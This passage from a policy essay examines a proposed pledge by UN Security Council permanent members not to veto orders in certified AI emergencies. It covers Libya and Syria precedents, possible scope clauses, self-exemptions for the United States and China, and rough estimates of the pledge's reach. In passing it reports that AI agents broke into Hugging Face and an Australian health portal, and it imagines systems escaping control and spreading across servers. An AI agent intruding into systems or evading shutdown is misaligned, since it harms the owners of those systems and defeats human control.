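Air strikes began two days later, and NATO soon took command. The strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi, but the campaign lasted seven months and helped the rebels win the war. The rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi on 20 October. The intervening governments had argued that civilians would not be safe while he held power. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change. Libya later split between rival governments and militias, and a new civil war began in 2014.

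Russia and China had withheld their vetoes, as a veto restraint pledge would require, and the result was a war they had not agreed to. They could not end the authorisation afterwards, because it had no end date and the Western members could have vetoed its repeal.

The Libya episode damaged the French initiative. According to Jeangène Vilmer, Fabius removed a paragraph on the responsibility to protect from the first French draft because he thought Libya had made the idea "toxic". Colleagues persuaded him to restore the idea implicitly. Brazil, India and South Africa suspected a hidden Western agenda, and discussions of the proposal kept returning to Libya. In April 2026, Russia still cited Libya to defend its veto of a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz.

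Jeangène Vilmer rejects the common view that the failure to veto resolution 1973 caused Libya's later disorder. He may be right, and without the intervention there might have been a massacre in Benghazi. But Russia and China also object to the lack of control, since a state that abstains has little say in how others use the authority a resolution gives them.

### Restraint without force

Illingworth proposes keeping the veto for force, sanctions and referrals to the International Criminal Court. Permanent members would give it up only for milder measures, such as humanitarian access, fact-finding and condemnation, where they could no longer justify a veto by warning of another Libya. Some readers will find this too weak, but Illingworth replies that the Council could still adopt harsher measures under its usual voting rules, and that restraint in small matters might build trust for larger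 ones.

He tests the idea on Syria. An October 2011 draft won nine votes but raised the possibility of sanctions, so his rule would still have allowed a veto. The rule would have covered the February 2012 draft, which ruled out force and did not mention sanctions. But he concedes that Russia and China might have vetoed that draft anyway, partly because it supported an Arab League plan for a "political transition".

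The rest of the record on Syria also suggests that fear of force was only part of the reason for the vetoes. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dislikes French Appeal to Limit Use of UN Veto* describes three of the first four drafts that Russia and China vetoed as threats of sanctions and the fourth as a referral to the International Criminal Court. Illingworth says one of the three did not threaten sanctions. In July 2020 the two states vetoed drafts that would have kept two border crossings open for humanitarian aid. Excluding force from a pledge would remove a respectable argument for such vetoes, but Russia would still have had a motive to protect its Syrian ally.

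### What the Council could order

Excluding force may do less harm in an AI emergency than in a massacre, because some of the fastest ways to stop an AI system do not require soldiers. Suppose again that the system runs in a third state that has an ally among the permanent members. The Council could choose among six kinds of measure, listed here in order of harshness.

A demand for information would require the host government to hand over activity logs and the locations of known copies of the AI. Letting it through would do the ally little harm, unless the records exposed its companies' secrets or its intelligence services. A company that had the logs could supply them within hours. But a demand alone would not stop the emergency, and a government that denies the problem may send an incomplete answer.

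Outside inspectors could check that answer. They might also see chips, models and customers' data belonging to the ally's companies, so the ally would have more to lose from veto restraint. Inspection usually takes weeks or months, as the chemical weapons investigation in Syria did in 2013. Remote checks would be quicker, but Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring of AI chips probably requires continuing physical access to them.

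An order to suspend a training run or switch off a deployed model could work within hours, but only on machines that the operator still controlled. If the system belongs to one of the ally's companies, a pause could help foreign competitors. The direct cost of pausing a training run is fairly modest, since a developer that saves its progress can resume later. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for ten days would cost about $72 million, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Switching off a deployed model could do more damage, because hospitals and banks may rely on it.

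Under an embargo on services, other states could block the machines' network connections and cloud accounts within hours, though they might also cut off ordinary users. An embargo on chips would take months to have much effect, because the chips already installed would keep running. The ally's exporters would also lose sales, and their customers might find another supplier.

Sanctions such as trade bans and asset freezes are meant to change a government's mind, which can take years. The nuclear deal with Iran came more than eight years after the Council first imposed sanctions on the country. The threat of sanctions might persuade a small state sooner, but is unlikely to do so within hours. A permanent member that withheld its veto would also be letting the Council damage a friendly country's economy, and perhaps its own trade.

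Force is the harshest measure and can follow a vote quickly. Before the vote on Libya, the French prime minister said that France would support military action within hours of approval, according to The Independent's *UN approves no-fly zone over Libya* (2011). For a permanent member, restraint could mean letting others bomb its ally, perhaps with its own engineers in the targeted building. The strike might also fail, since it would destroy only the copies of the AI that the attackers had located.

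Harsher measures are not always faster. An order to disconnect a system is milder than sanctions and could work months sooner. A pledge that left out sanctions and chip embargoes would therefore lose fairly little in an emergency where the Council has thirty days to act.

### Three scope clauses

The simplest clause would cover every measure:

> Signatories will not vote against any draft resolution on a certified AI emergency.

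This clause would never be too narrow, but it would let sponsors attach almost anything to a real emergency. A draft could order a country to disconnect the dangerous servers and also to expel American troops. Jeangène Vilmer describes a similar danger in civil wars where both sides commit atrocities. With the veto suspended, Russia could seek authority to use force against only one side. Nine members would still have to agree, but some might accept a bad demand to get the urgent one. A permanent member that remembers Libya would also reject the clause because it covers the use of force.

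A second version would leave force out:

> Signatories will not vote against any draft resolution on a certified AI emergency unless it authorises armed force.

A pledge that didn't cover military force would be easier to sign, but it could produce weak resolutions. If the host government ignored an order to disconnect the system, the Council could pass another order, cut the country's links or impose sanctions. Any permanent member could still veto a military response.

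Sponsors might also propose a weak text to block a stronger one. American and British officials feared such "spoiler" resolutions, and Russia had its own draft on Libya ready just before the vote on resolution 1973. Jeangène Vilmer replies that an ineffective resolution does little harm, because once a government has ignored it, the Council has a better case for coercion. That argument is reasonable for a conflict that lasts months, but an AI system could spread widely while the Council waited for the weak text to fail.

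The meaning of "force" is also uncertain. The Council might authorise states to break into the servers remotely and delete the system, which is not clearly either an interruption of communications under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. Remote deletion might be the quickest way to deal with a government that refuses to act, but it would also give foreign intelligence services an excuse to enter that government's networks. The drafters should therefore say whether the clause covers it.

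The third option is a closed list:

> Signatories will not vote against a draft resolution that contains only measures on the agreed list.

Such a list would keep out hostile additions, and each government would know exactly what it was accepting, but the list would become outdated. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban groups of more than sixteen H100 chips, a type widely used for AI, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. A list based on that limit would miss a system spread across thousands of smaller machines. A list that let the Council stop only large training runs would cover less of the danger as training methods improved. Signatories could update the list, but any that disliked a new measure could refuse to accept it.

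A better clause would describe what the measures are for and leave the technique open:

> Signatories will not vote against a draft resolution if all its measures serve to identify, isolate or switch off the certified AI system. The draft must specify who will carry them out, go no further than the certifiers consider necessary, and expire within thirty days. It must not authorise armed force.

The requirements about who acts, how far they may go and when they must stop would answer the questions Churkin raised in 2011. The Council could renew the measures only by another vote.

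| Draft resolution | All measures | All except force | Agreed list | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the system for thirty days | Yes | Yes | Yes, if listed | Yes |
| Disconnect it and expel foreign troops | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bomb the data centre | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use a shutdown method invented after the pledge | Yes | Yes, unless it counts as force | No, until signatories update the list | Yes, unless it counts as force |

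Under the purpose clause, a determined host government could still refuse to obey, which is the main weakness of any pledge without force. The clause also gives the certifiers more power, because they would judge the remedy as well as the danger, and governments may resist that. But the alternative is to let each signatory decide whether an order goes too far, which would bring back most of the problems with the word "credible".

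### Threats before the vote

None of these clauses would stop a signatory from threatening a veto while diplomats were still drafting the resolution. Security Council Report says that open or implied threats have helped to prevent meaningful action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Such threats are hard to trace because a written record exists only if the sponsors circulate the draft as a Council document, which they usually do only when they expect it to pass.

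A clear scope clause would help a little, because sponsors could put a covered draft to the vote and the signatory would have to abstain or openly break its promise. The signatory could still bargain with measures outside the clause, for instance by offering not to veto sanctions if the sponsors dropped inspections. Sponsors could avoid this by putting the covered measures in a separate draft.

The pledge could also explicitly mention veto threats. In February 2015 the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, asked the permanent members "not to use, or threaten to use" the veto in atrocity cases unless they publicly proposed a credible alternative. An AI pledge could go further and forbid all threats to veto covered drafts, requiring a signatory with objections to circulate its own wording within, say, twelve hours. The ban would cover open threats, but not a private remark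 that a government was unhappy with the text.

Signatories could limit such pressure by agreeing on a model resolution in advance. Diplomats would then only have to fill in the system, its known locations, the measures and the end date.

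## Why leading AI states would sign for others and not for themselves

The purpose clause is easiest to accept when the dangerous system runs in a third state. The United States and China might agree not to veto an order about another country's servers, but they would be much slower to accept one about servers in Virginia or Guizhou. The hardest of the four choices is therefore whether to allow a self-exemption, a clause that excludes a signatory's own conduct or vital interests from the pledge.

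### The Council meeting of September 2026

All five permanent members took a position on international control of AI in September 2026, though none appears to have discussed the veto. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened ministers on 23 September for what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry.

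France had been moving in this direction for some time. On 31 December 2025 it supported a statement on AI and international security initiated by Slovenia, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. At the September meeting, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news agency report (Shang and Tan, 2026).

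The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, also wanted a single set of global standards, but planned to pursue them through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, rejected the whole approach, saying that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

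China took nearly the opposite line. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes this as a call for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But China gives up little by supporting UN oversight, because it can veto whatever the Council tries to do with it. Russia's deputy representative said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus among governments.

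Given these positions, the United States and Russia would refuse a pledge that covered their own territory. China's position is less clear because China has supported shared governance but has not publicly offered to let the Council give orders to Chinese companies.

The four invited speakers asked for more than most governments did. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate ways to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security. He also suggested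 starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did. A common definition would supply much of the trigger for an AI pledge, and certifiers would get much of their evidence from the traces. Altman also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The heads of two leading American companies were therefore asking for more international oversight than their own government would accept, although neither seems to have asked the Council for power to shut their systems down.

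### The American–Chinese incident channel

Two days later the United States and China agreed on a much narrower measure, which the White House announced after a summit in Washington as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel but called it one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements, which also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The two countries planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit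 of talking*.

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The two names could also cause disputes, since a government might argue that an accident with an ordinary model did not involve "super intelligence".

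Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. China's public summary did not list those topics. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not go into what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. None of these accounts mentions a threshold for reporting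 incidents.

The channel applies to each government's own models, so Washington and Beijing accept some rules about their own AI. But they have agreed only to warn each other, not to take instructions, and without a common threshold, each decides for itself whether it has anything to report.

A declaration issued the same day in Shenzhen suggests something similar. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders commit themselves "as permanent members" to reforming the UN and call state consent paramount. They do not mention AI or the veto. The remark about consent comes in a sentence on officials' immunity and the International Criminal Court, which has had an arrest warrant out for Vladimir Putin since 2023, according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against 'abusing its jurisdiction'*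 (2026). Reading it as a policy on AI emergencies would be a stretch. Still, the three permanent members that have signed neither atrocity pledge chose to stress state consent, which a Chapter VII order does not require from the state that receives it.

### Motives for an exemption

The American government treats its lead in AI as an economic asset and a means of defence. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a conference in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent argued in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were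 already using.

If a lead in AI provides security, a pause that binds only one side makes that side less secure. A thirty-day order against an American training run would give Chinese developers a month to catch up. China has a similar reason to dislike interruptions, because it is trying to build its own supply of AI chips and Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls continued through the Shenzhen meeting.

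Secrecy gives both governments another motive. Activity logs could reveal what a model can do, how its developer trained it and which agencies use it. If the emergency began in a classified military programme, the government might refuse to admit the programme existed. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that the United States and China start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. That is sensible for a dialogue, but certifiers would need the sensitive information too.

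Each government also fears a false alarm from its rival. At the error rates assumed earlier, a rule requiring two of three certifiers to agree would produce about 0.7 false alarms in twenty years. If four fifths of the candidate incidents involved American companies, the United States could expect about 0.6 false alarms against itself in that time, while an advocate of veto restraint such as Liechtenstein could expect almost none. The clause is therefore a far greater burden on the leading AI states than on its likely advocates.

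Even so, 0.6 false alarms in twenty years is not many, and the Council would still need nine votes to issue an order in response to each one. Governments are probably more worried about deliberate accusations than about honest mistakes. A rival could raise an alarm just before a product launch, or use one to demand records that its spies had failed to get.

Domestic politics would make the pledge harder for a US president to keep than to sign. He could sign it without the Senate because it would be a political promise, and his successor could drop it just as easily. If he kept it, he would have to explain to voters why he had let foreign governments close an American data centre.

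The president might also lack clear legal authority to carry out the order. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets him enforce Council measures by cutting trade and communications between the United States and a foreign country, but it does not clearly let him shut down servers at home. He therefore has clearer authority to isolate a foreign AI system than to carry out an order against an American one.

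Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi's. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, but it is unclear whether this makes a pledge without exemptions more likely, because a party can favour stricter AI laws at home and still object to a Council in which China and Russia vote. Xi faces no such elections, but he would probably not want to be seen obeying a foreign order to shut down a leading Chinese company.

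### Whether the exemption is defensible

Defenders of the exemption can argue that no great power will let others halt a programme it considers vital, whatever it has signed. This is the old argument for the veto, and it is stronger under the trigger proposed earlier, by which an emergency exists only if the host government cannot or will not stop the system.

If the American government could not stop an AI system in Virginia, it would probably ask for help and have no wish to veto it. If it could stop the system but refused, it presumably thought the programme was worth the risk or did not believe there was a risk. It would then almost certainly break a pledge that covered systems on American soil. Exempting those systems would give up only a promise the government was not going to keep, and would avoid a public breach that might discredit the pledge in other cases.

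The Council could not easily enforce the order anyway, because it has no means of coercing a permanent member with nuclear weapons and no state is likely to try on its behalf.

This argument is strong, but it depends on governments knowing what they want. In a real emergency, the company might be reassuring the White House while the intelligence agencies were alarmed, and officials might disagree for days. A prior promise to abstain could settle that disagreement in favour of caution. A Security Council order would also have some effect without force, because other states would have to carry out their part of it and could cut the system's links from their side.

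The main objection to exempting the United States and China is that the pledge would then leave out the largest source of danger. American and Chinese companies train the most capable models, and American companies' agents were responsible for the intrusions that became public in the summer of 2026.

The exemption would also look unfair to everyone else. A third state would have to accept that its protector might abandon it in an emergency, perhaps over a system that an American or Chinese company had built, while that company's home government kept its veto. Some of these third states sit on the Council, and a draft resolution needs at least four of their votes.

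The defenders are probably right about what the United States and China would sign, at least for now. The objection matters more when judging how much safer the pledge would make the world. A self-exempting pledge could still cover an American system after it had spread to servers abroad, but not earlier, when it would be easiest to stop.

### Earlier exemptions

In 2001, the ICISS commissioners exempted cases involving a permanent member's "vital state interests" from their proposal for veto restraint over massacres. Security Council Report takes the exception, which applied even when large numbers of lives were at stake, as a sign of how sensitive the subject was. Fabius made a similar exception in 2013, arguing that his proposal had to be realistic.

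Neither text defined a vital interest or named anyone to judge whether one was at stake. Russia could have cited its naval base at Tartus to justify vetoes on Syria, and the United States could have cited its alliance with Israel to justify vetoes on Gaza. A vital-interests exception can therefore protect a signatory's allies as well as the signatory. For AI, it might cover any country where an American or Chinese company owns a data centre. An exemption limited to a signatory's own territory would be much narrower.

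The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal agreement can still attract nearly every state. It entered into force in 1970 and recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The same five hold permanent seats on the Security Council. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to prove it. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

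About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably helped, though it was not the only reason. India, which never joined, has long called it discriminatory, and many members complain that the five nuclear-armed states it recognizes have not kept their promise to disarm.

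The analogy with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly fails because the treaty mainly aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It could exempt the five existing nuclear powers and still achieve much of that aim. An AI pledge is meant to stop dangerous systems wherever they are, and the most dangerous ones are likely to appear first in the countries that would be exempt.

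American support for General Assembly debates on the veto is a more encouraging precedent. The United States co-sponsored resolution 76/262 when Russia was the obvious target, but the resolution does not exempt its sponsors, and the Assembly has since debated American vetoes too. A rule written in general terms can apply to a government that supported it to embarrass a rival.

### The Charter's own rule

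Article 27(3), the Charter's neglected duty to abstain, is the opposite of a self-exemption. It requires a state to abstain from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, where its own conduct is at issue, but lets it vote freely on other states' disputes.

Members still followed the rule in 1947, when Britain did not vote on the Council's recommendation that it and Albania take their dispute over mines in the Corfu Channel to the International Court of Justice. In 1960 Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022, by contrast, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the veto stood even though Norway objected that a party to the conflict should have abstained.

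The Charter does not say who decides whether a dispute exists or which states are parties to it. A member can call the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or deny that it is a party. Other permanent members have little reason to object, because each may someday want to vote on a dispute of its own. An AI pledge without a certifier would have the same weakness.

The rule would also not cover the most important votes in an AI emergency, because it does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States could still veto an order to disconnect an American system. The rule could apply to milder steps, such as recommendations. If Australia had brought OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health statistics portal to the Council as a dispute with the United States, the United States would arguably have had to abstain on a recommendation that it share the records.

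### Targets and likely blockers

With a self-exemption, much of a permanent member's pledge would make no difference. If a draft resolution has nine votes, the pledge rescues it only if every permanent member that would otherwise have vetoed it has signed and cannot claim the exemption.

If a draft resolution ordered China to disconnect a system in Guizhou, the United States would probably support it or abstain, with or without the pledge. China would veto the draft without the pledge, and the exemption would still allow it to. The draft would fail either way, so the American promise not to shield China requires no sacrifice from the United States and doesn't change the outcome. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese promise about a system in Virginia.

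The United States might, however, want to veto even a draft against China if American companies depended on the servers or if it feared a precedent for the "global governance" that Kratsios rejected. Its promise would then keep it from casting a veto it wanted to cast, but China would veto the draft anyway, so the outcome would not change.

The result can differ when the system runs in a third state. Suppose Russia wants to protect the host government and nobody else objects. Without a pledge, Russia vetoes the draft. If Russia has signed, the exemption does not apply, because neither its territory nor its conduct is involved. It has to abstain, and the draft passes. If China also wants to protect the host, the draft passes only if China has signed too.

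The next table assumes that every draft has nine votes and that each signatory may exempt only systems on its own territory. The likely blockers are guesses based on past vetoes and alliances.

| Where the system runs | Likely blocker | Does a self-exempting pledge change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | No, because it is exempt |
| China | China, perhaps with Russia | No, because China is exempt |
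| Russia | Russia, perhaps with China | No, because Russia is exempt |
| United Kingdom or France | The host, perhaps with the United States | No, if the host claims the exemption |
| Third state close to the United States | United States | Yes, if the United States has signed |
| Third state close to Russia | Russia, often with China | Yes, if every state that would have vetoed has signed |
| Third state close to China | China, often with Russia | Yes, if every state that would have vetoed has signed |
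| Third state that no permanent member protects | None | No, because the draft would pass anyway |

Three of the eight rows contain a "yes", and all three depend on signatures from states that have rejected the atrocity pledges. A British or French signature would affect these rows only if that state would otherwise have vetoed a draft about a third state, which looks unlikely.

The result also depends on what counts as a state's own system. Chinese companies have been renting computing power in overseas data centres that use American chips. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule that requires licences for certain chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and limits how much companies headquartered in China can use data centres on a large scale, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

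A Chinese company's model could get out of control in a Malaysian data centre that an American company owns. If the exemption depended on ownership, the United States could claim it for the building and the chips, and China could claim it for the model. If it depended on vital interests, both could claim it without much explanation. Only a test based on territory would treat Malaysia as the sole host and hold both states to their pledge not to veto. The drafters should choose territory, because the other tests would exempt more of the cases the pledge could cover.

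### Narrowing the exemption

The United States and China could each agree to give up its exemption only if the other did the same. The United States would then accept orders about systems in Virginia, and China would accept them about systems in Guizhou.

The value of this bargain to the United States depends on how it weighs a false alarm against a real Chinese emergency. Suppose one real emergency occurs in twenty years, with a one-in-four chance that it begins in China, and that Beijing would otherwise veto the response half the time. If the certifiers recognise 90 per cent of emergencies, reciprocity would prevent about 0.11 Chinese vetoes (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9) but expose the United States to about 0.6 false alarms. The bargain would be worth it if a Chinese emergency that the Council failed to stop were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm against an American company.

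Based on these invented numbers, the cost is not obviously too high. At the rental price assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for thirty days would cost about $216 million, far less than a fifth of the damage from a disaster that killed thousands of people. The comparison is closer for a deployed model that hospitals and banks rely on. The rate of honest mistakes is therefore not a very good reason to refuse reciprocity. Fears about secrets, hostile accusations and lost leadership are better reasons, but the calculation leaves them out.

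Reciprocity is also hard to enforce when emergencies are rare. The New START treaty allowed Russia and the United States up to eighteen inspections each a year, so either could respond quickly if the other refused one. If an AI emergency happened only once in a generation, a government that broke its promise might never face another in which it could be punished. The two governments could start with something more frequent, such as reporting incidents through the new channel. They could then promise not to veto requests for information about each other's certified emergencies, which would go only slightly beyond Article 27(3).

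The nuclear treaty suggests another way to limit the exemption. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to international inspectors, except those with direct significance for national security. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. An AI pledge could similarly cover commercial systems and exempt military ones. The line would be less clear because armed forces use commercial models, but the exemption would no longer cover the whole industry.

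It might also help to allow the exemption only for the pledge's first five years, in the hope that trust would grow. But signatories that liked their exemption would probably extend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an original term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without ending the five nuclear powers' special status.

Limiting the exemption to 72 hours in each emergency is more promising. The home government would have that long to stop the system on its own, and would lose the exemption if it failed. This fits the purpose of the trigger, and most competent governments would stop the system before the deadline. The drawback is that a fast incident could spread abroad before the exemption ran out.

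The United States and China would find a duty to explain their vetoes easiest to accept. According to Security Council Report, the five small states' 2012 proposal applied even to a member that only intended to cast a veto, and would have sent its explanation to the whole UN as a Council document. In an AI emergency, an explanation before the vote would be more useful than a debate up to ten working days after it. The government would have to say that it was claiming the exemption, who was responsible for stopping the system and what they had done so far. It could lie or plead secrecy, but the certifiers could compare its account with evidence from other countries.

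A clause that combined the explanation with the time limit might read:

> A signatory may vote against a draft about an AI system on its own territory only if it first states publicly what it is doing to stop the system. Once 72 hours have passed since certification, it may vote against the draft only if the certifiers also find that the system is under control.

The United States and China might accept the first sentence, since they already explain their vetoes to the General Assembly. The second sentence would let outsiders decide when an American or Chinese government had run out of time, and neither has shown any sign of agreeing to that.

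## What a partial pledge would still achieve

The United States and China are unlikely to let outsiders decide when they have run out of time to deal with an AI emergency themselves, so any AI pledge that governments sign soon will probably be partial. France and the United Kingdom could be the only permanent members to sign, as with the ACT Code of Conduct. All five permanent members could sign a text that exempts their own territory. Or the United States and China could agree on a narrower pledge that covers only third states and non-state groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

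### Three partial versions

If only France and the United Kingdom signed, almost nothing would change in the Council, because neither is likely to veto a draft resolution on AI. The United States, China and Russia could still veto one.

Britain and France, the two signatories, could at least make the pledge without exempting emergencies on their own soil. They would risk little, because they host few AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's role as marginal, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, says the same of France. The Council could then act on an emergency in London or Paris unless another permanent member vetoed it, perhaps because an American company owned the data centre. This would make the world only slightly safer, but two permanent members would have accepted that the Council may switch off machines on their territory.

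A text that all five signed with a self-exemption would cover many more cases. Each of the five could still block an order about a system at home, but the Council could act on a system in any third state, even one with a protector among the five. Some of these states may soon host more American systems. According to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, Silicon Valley is considering moving some of its computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hope to attract it. Today the United States could veto an order about a Gulf data centre, but under this text it would have to abstain.

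The American–Chinese version might read:

> The United States and China will not vote against a covered draft resolution if the AI system runs outside both countries, or if the people using it act without the authority of any state.

Russia would not be bound by this text and could still protect an ally by vetoing an order. But unlike the five-power version, the text would cover a terrorist group that rented servers in Virginia or Guizhou. The American and Chinese governments would give up little by agreeing to this, since either would want to stop such a group anyway. The Council agreed on something similar in 2004, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

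The drafters would have to be careful about companies, because OpenAI and Alibaba are not states. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, which would probably leave out a company that trains models legally. But if the company lost control of a model, lawyers could argue that the definition applied because no government had authorised the escape. The United States and China would surely want the text to exclude their own companies' accidents at home.

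### An estimate of reach

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If France, Russia and the United Kingdom together have 2 per cent, which is a guess, then states without a veto have 16 of the remaining 18 per cent.

Suppose 100 AI emergencies are spread across countries in proportion to computing power, and each has a draft resolution with nine votes. If permanent members always block orders about their own territory, the Council cannot act in the 84 emergencies that occur there. Suppose also that half of the orders about the other 16 each face at least one permanent member that wants to block them. A pledge could then make a difference only in those eight emergencies, since the Council can act in the other eight without one.

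The number of those eight drafts that a pledge would save depends on who would have vetoed them. Of the 42 drafts blocked between October 2015 and October 2026, the United States blocked 11, Russia alone 19, and Russia and China together 12. If vetoes on AI followed the same pattern, the five-power pledge would save all eight drafts, the American–Chinese pledge about two, and a Franco-British pledge none.

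China's signature matters in the five-power text because about two of the eight drafts would otherwise face a joint Russian and Chinese veto. It doesn't raise the figure for the American–Chinese text, because China has not vetoed anything without Russia since the pledges began, and Russia would still veto the drafts that China stopped opposing. All of that text's gain comes from the American signature, although the United States would be unlikely to sign without China.

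However, computing power is a rather poor guide to where the emergencies that reach the Council would happen. The trigger proposed earlier applies only if the host government cannot or will not stop the system, and a small state with few technical staff is more likely to fail than the United States. If permanent members failed to stop a dangerous system one time in twenty and third states one time in four, third states would account for about 49 of every 100 emergencies that meet the trigger, even with only 16 per cent of the computing power.

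| Signatories | Opened by the pledge (by computing power) | Still blocked | Opened by the pledge (adjusted for government failure) | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and the United Kingdom | 0 | 92 | 0 | 76 |
| All five, with a self-exemption | 8 | 84 | 24 | 51 |
| United States and China, narrow text | 2 | 90 | 6 | 69 |

The Council could act in the rest without a pledge. The table leaves out the few emergencies that might occur in France or Britain. It also assumes that signatories keep their word and that the certifiers recognise every emergency.

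The adjusted figures are more realistic, but they depend heavily on invented failure rates. The figures based on computing power are also uncertain. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If its 10 per cent figure for China leaves out those chips, the true share is nearer 15 per cent. With either correction, the five-power text would rescue about five drafts instead of eight.

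If a real emergency happened once in twenty years, as assumed earlier, the five-power text would rescue a resolution about once in 250 years on the first set of figures and once in 80 years on the second. Those rescues would be rare, but a promise with few drawbacks may still be worth making if the disaster it helps prevent could kill millions. If emergencies happened every year, the same text would rescue a resolution every four to thirteen years.

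### Built in one country, run in another

A system's developer, its servers and its victims may be in three different countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable AI models by the country of the institutions behind them. For 2025 it lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The list comes from a hand-picked database, and a model with authors in two countries can appear twice.

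If Hong Kong is counted with China, 83 of these 89 entries belong to permanent members. An exemption for any system built by a signatory's companies would therefore cover most AI emergencies, wherever they occurred. If every home state used it, the number of rescued drafts would fall from eight to fewer than one. This is another reason to base the exemption on territory.

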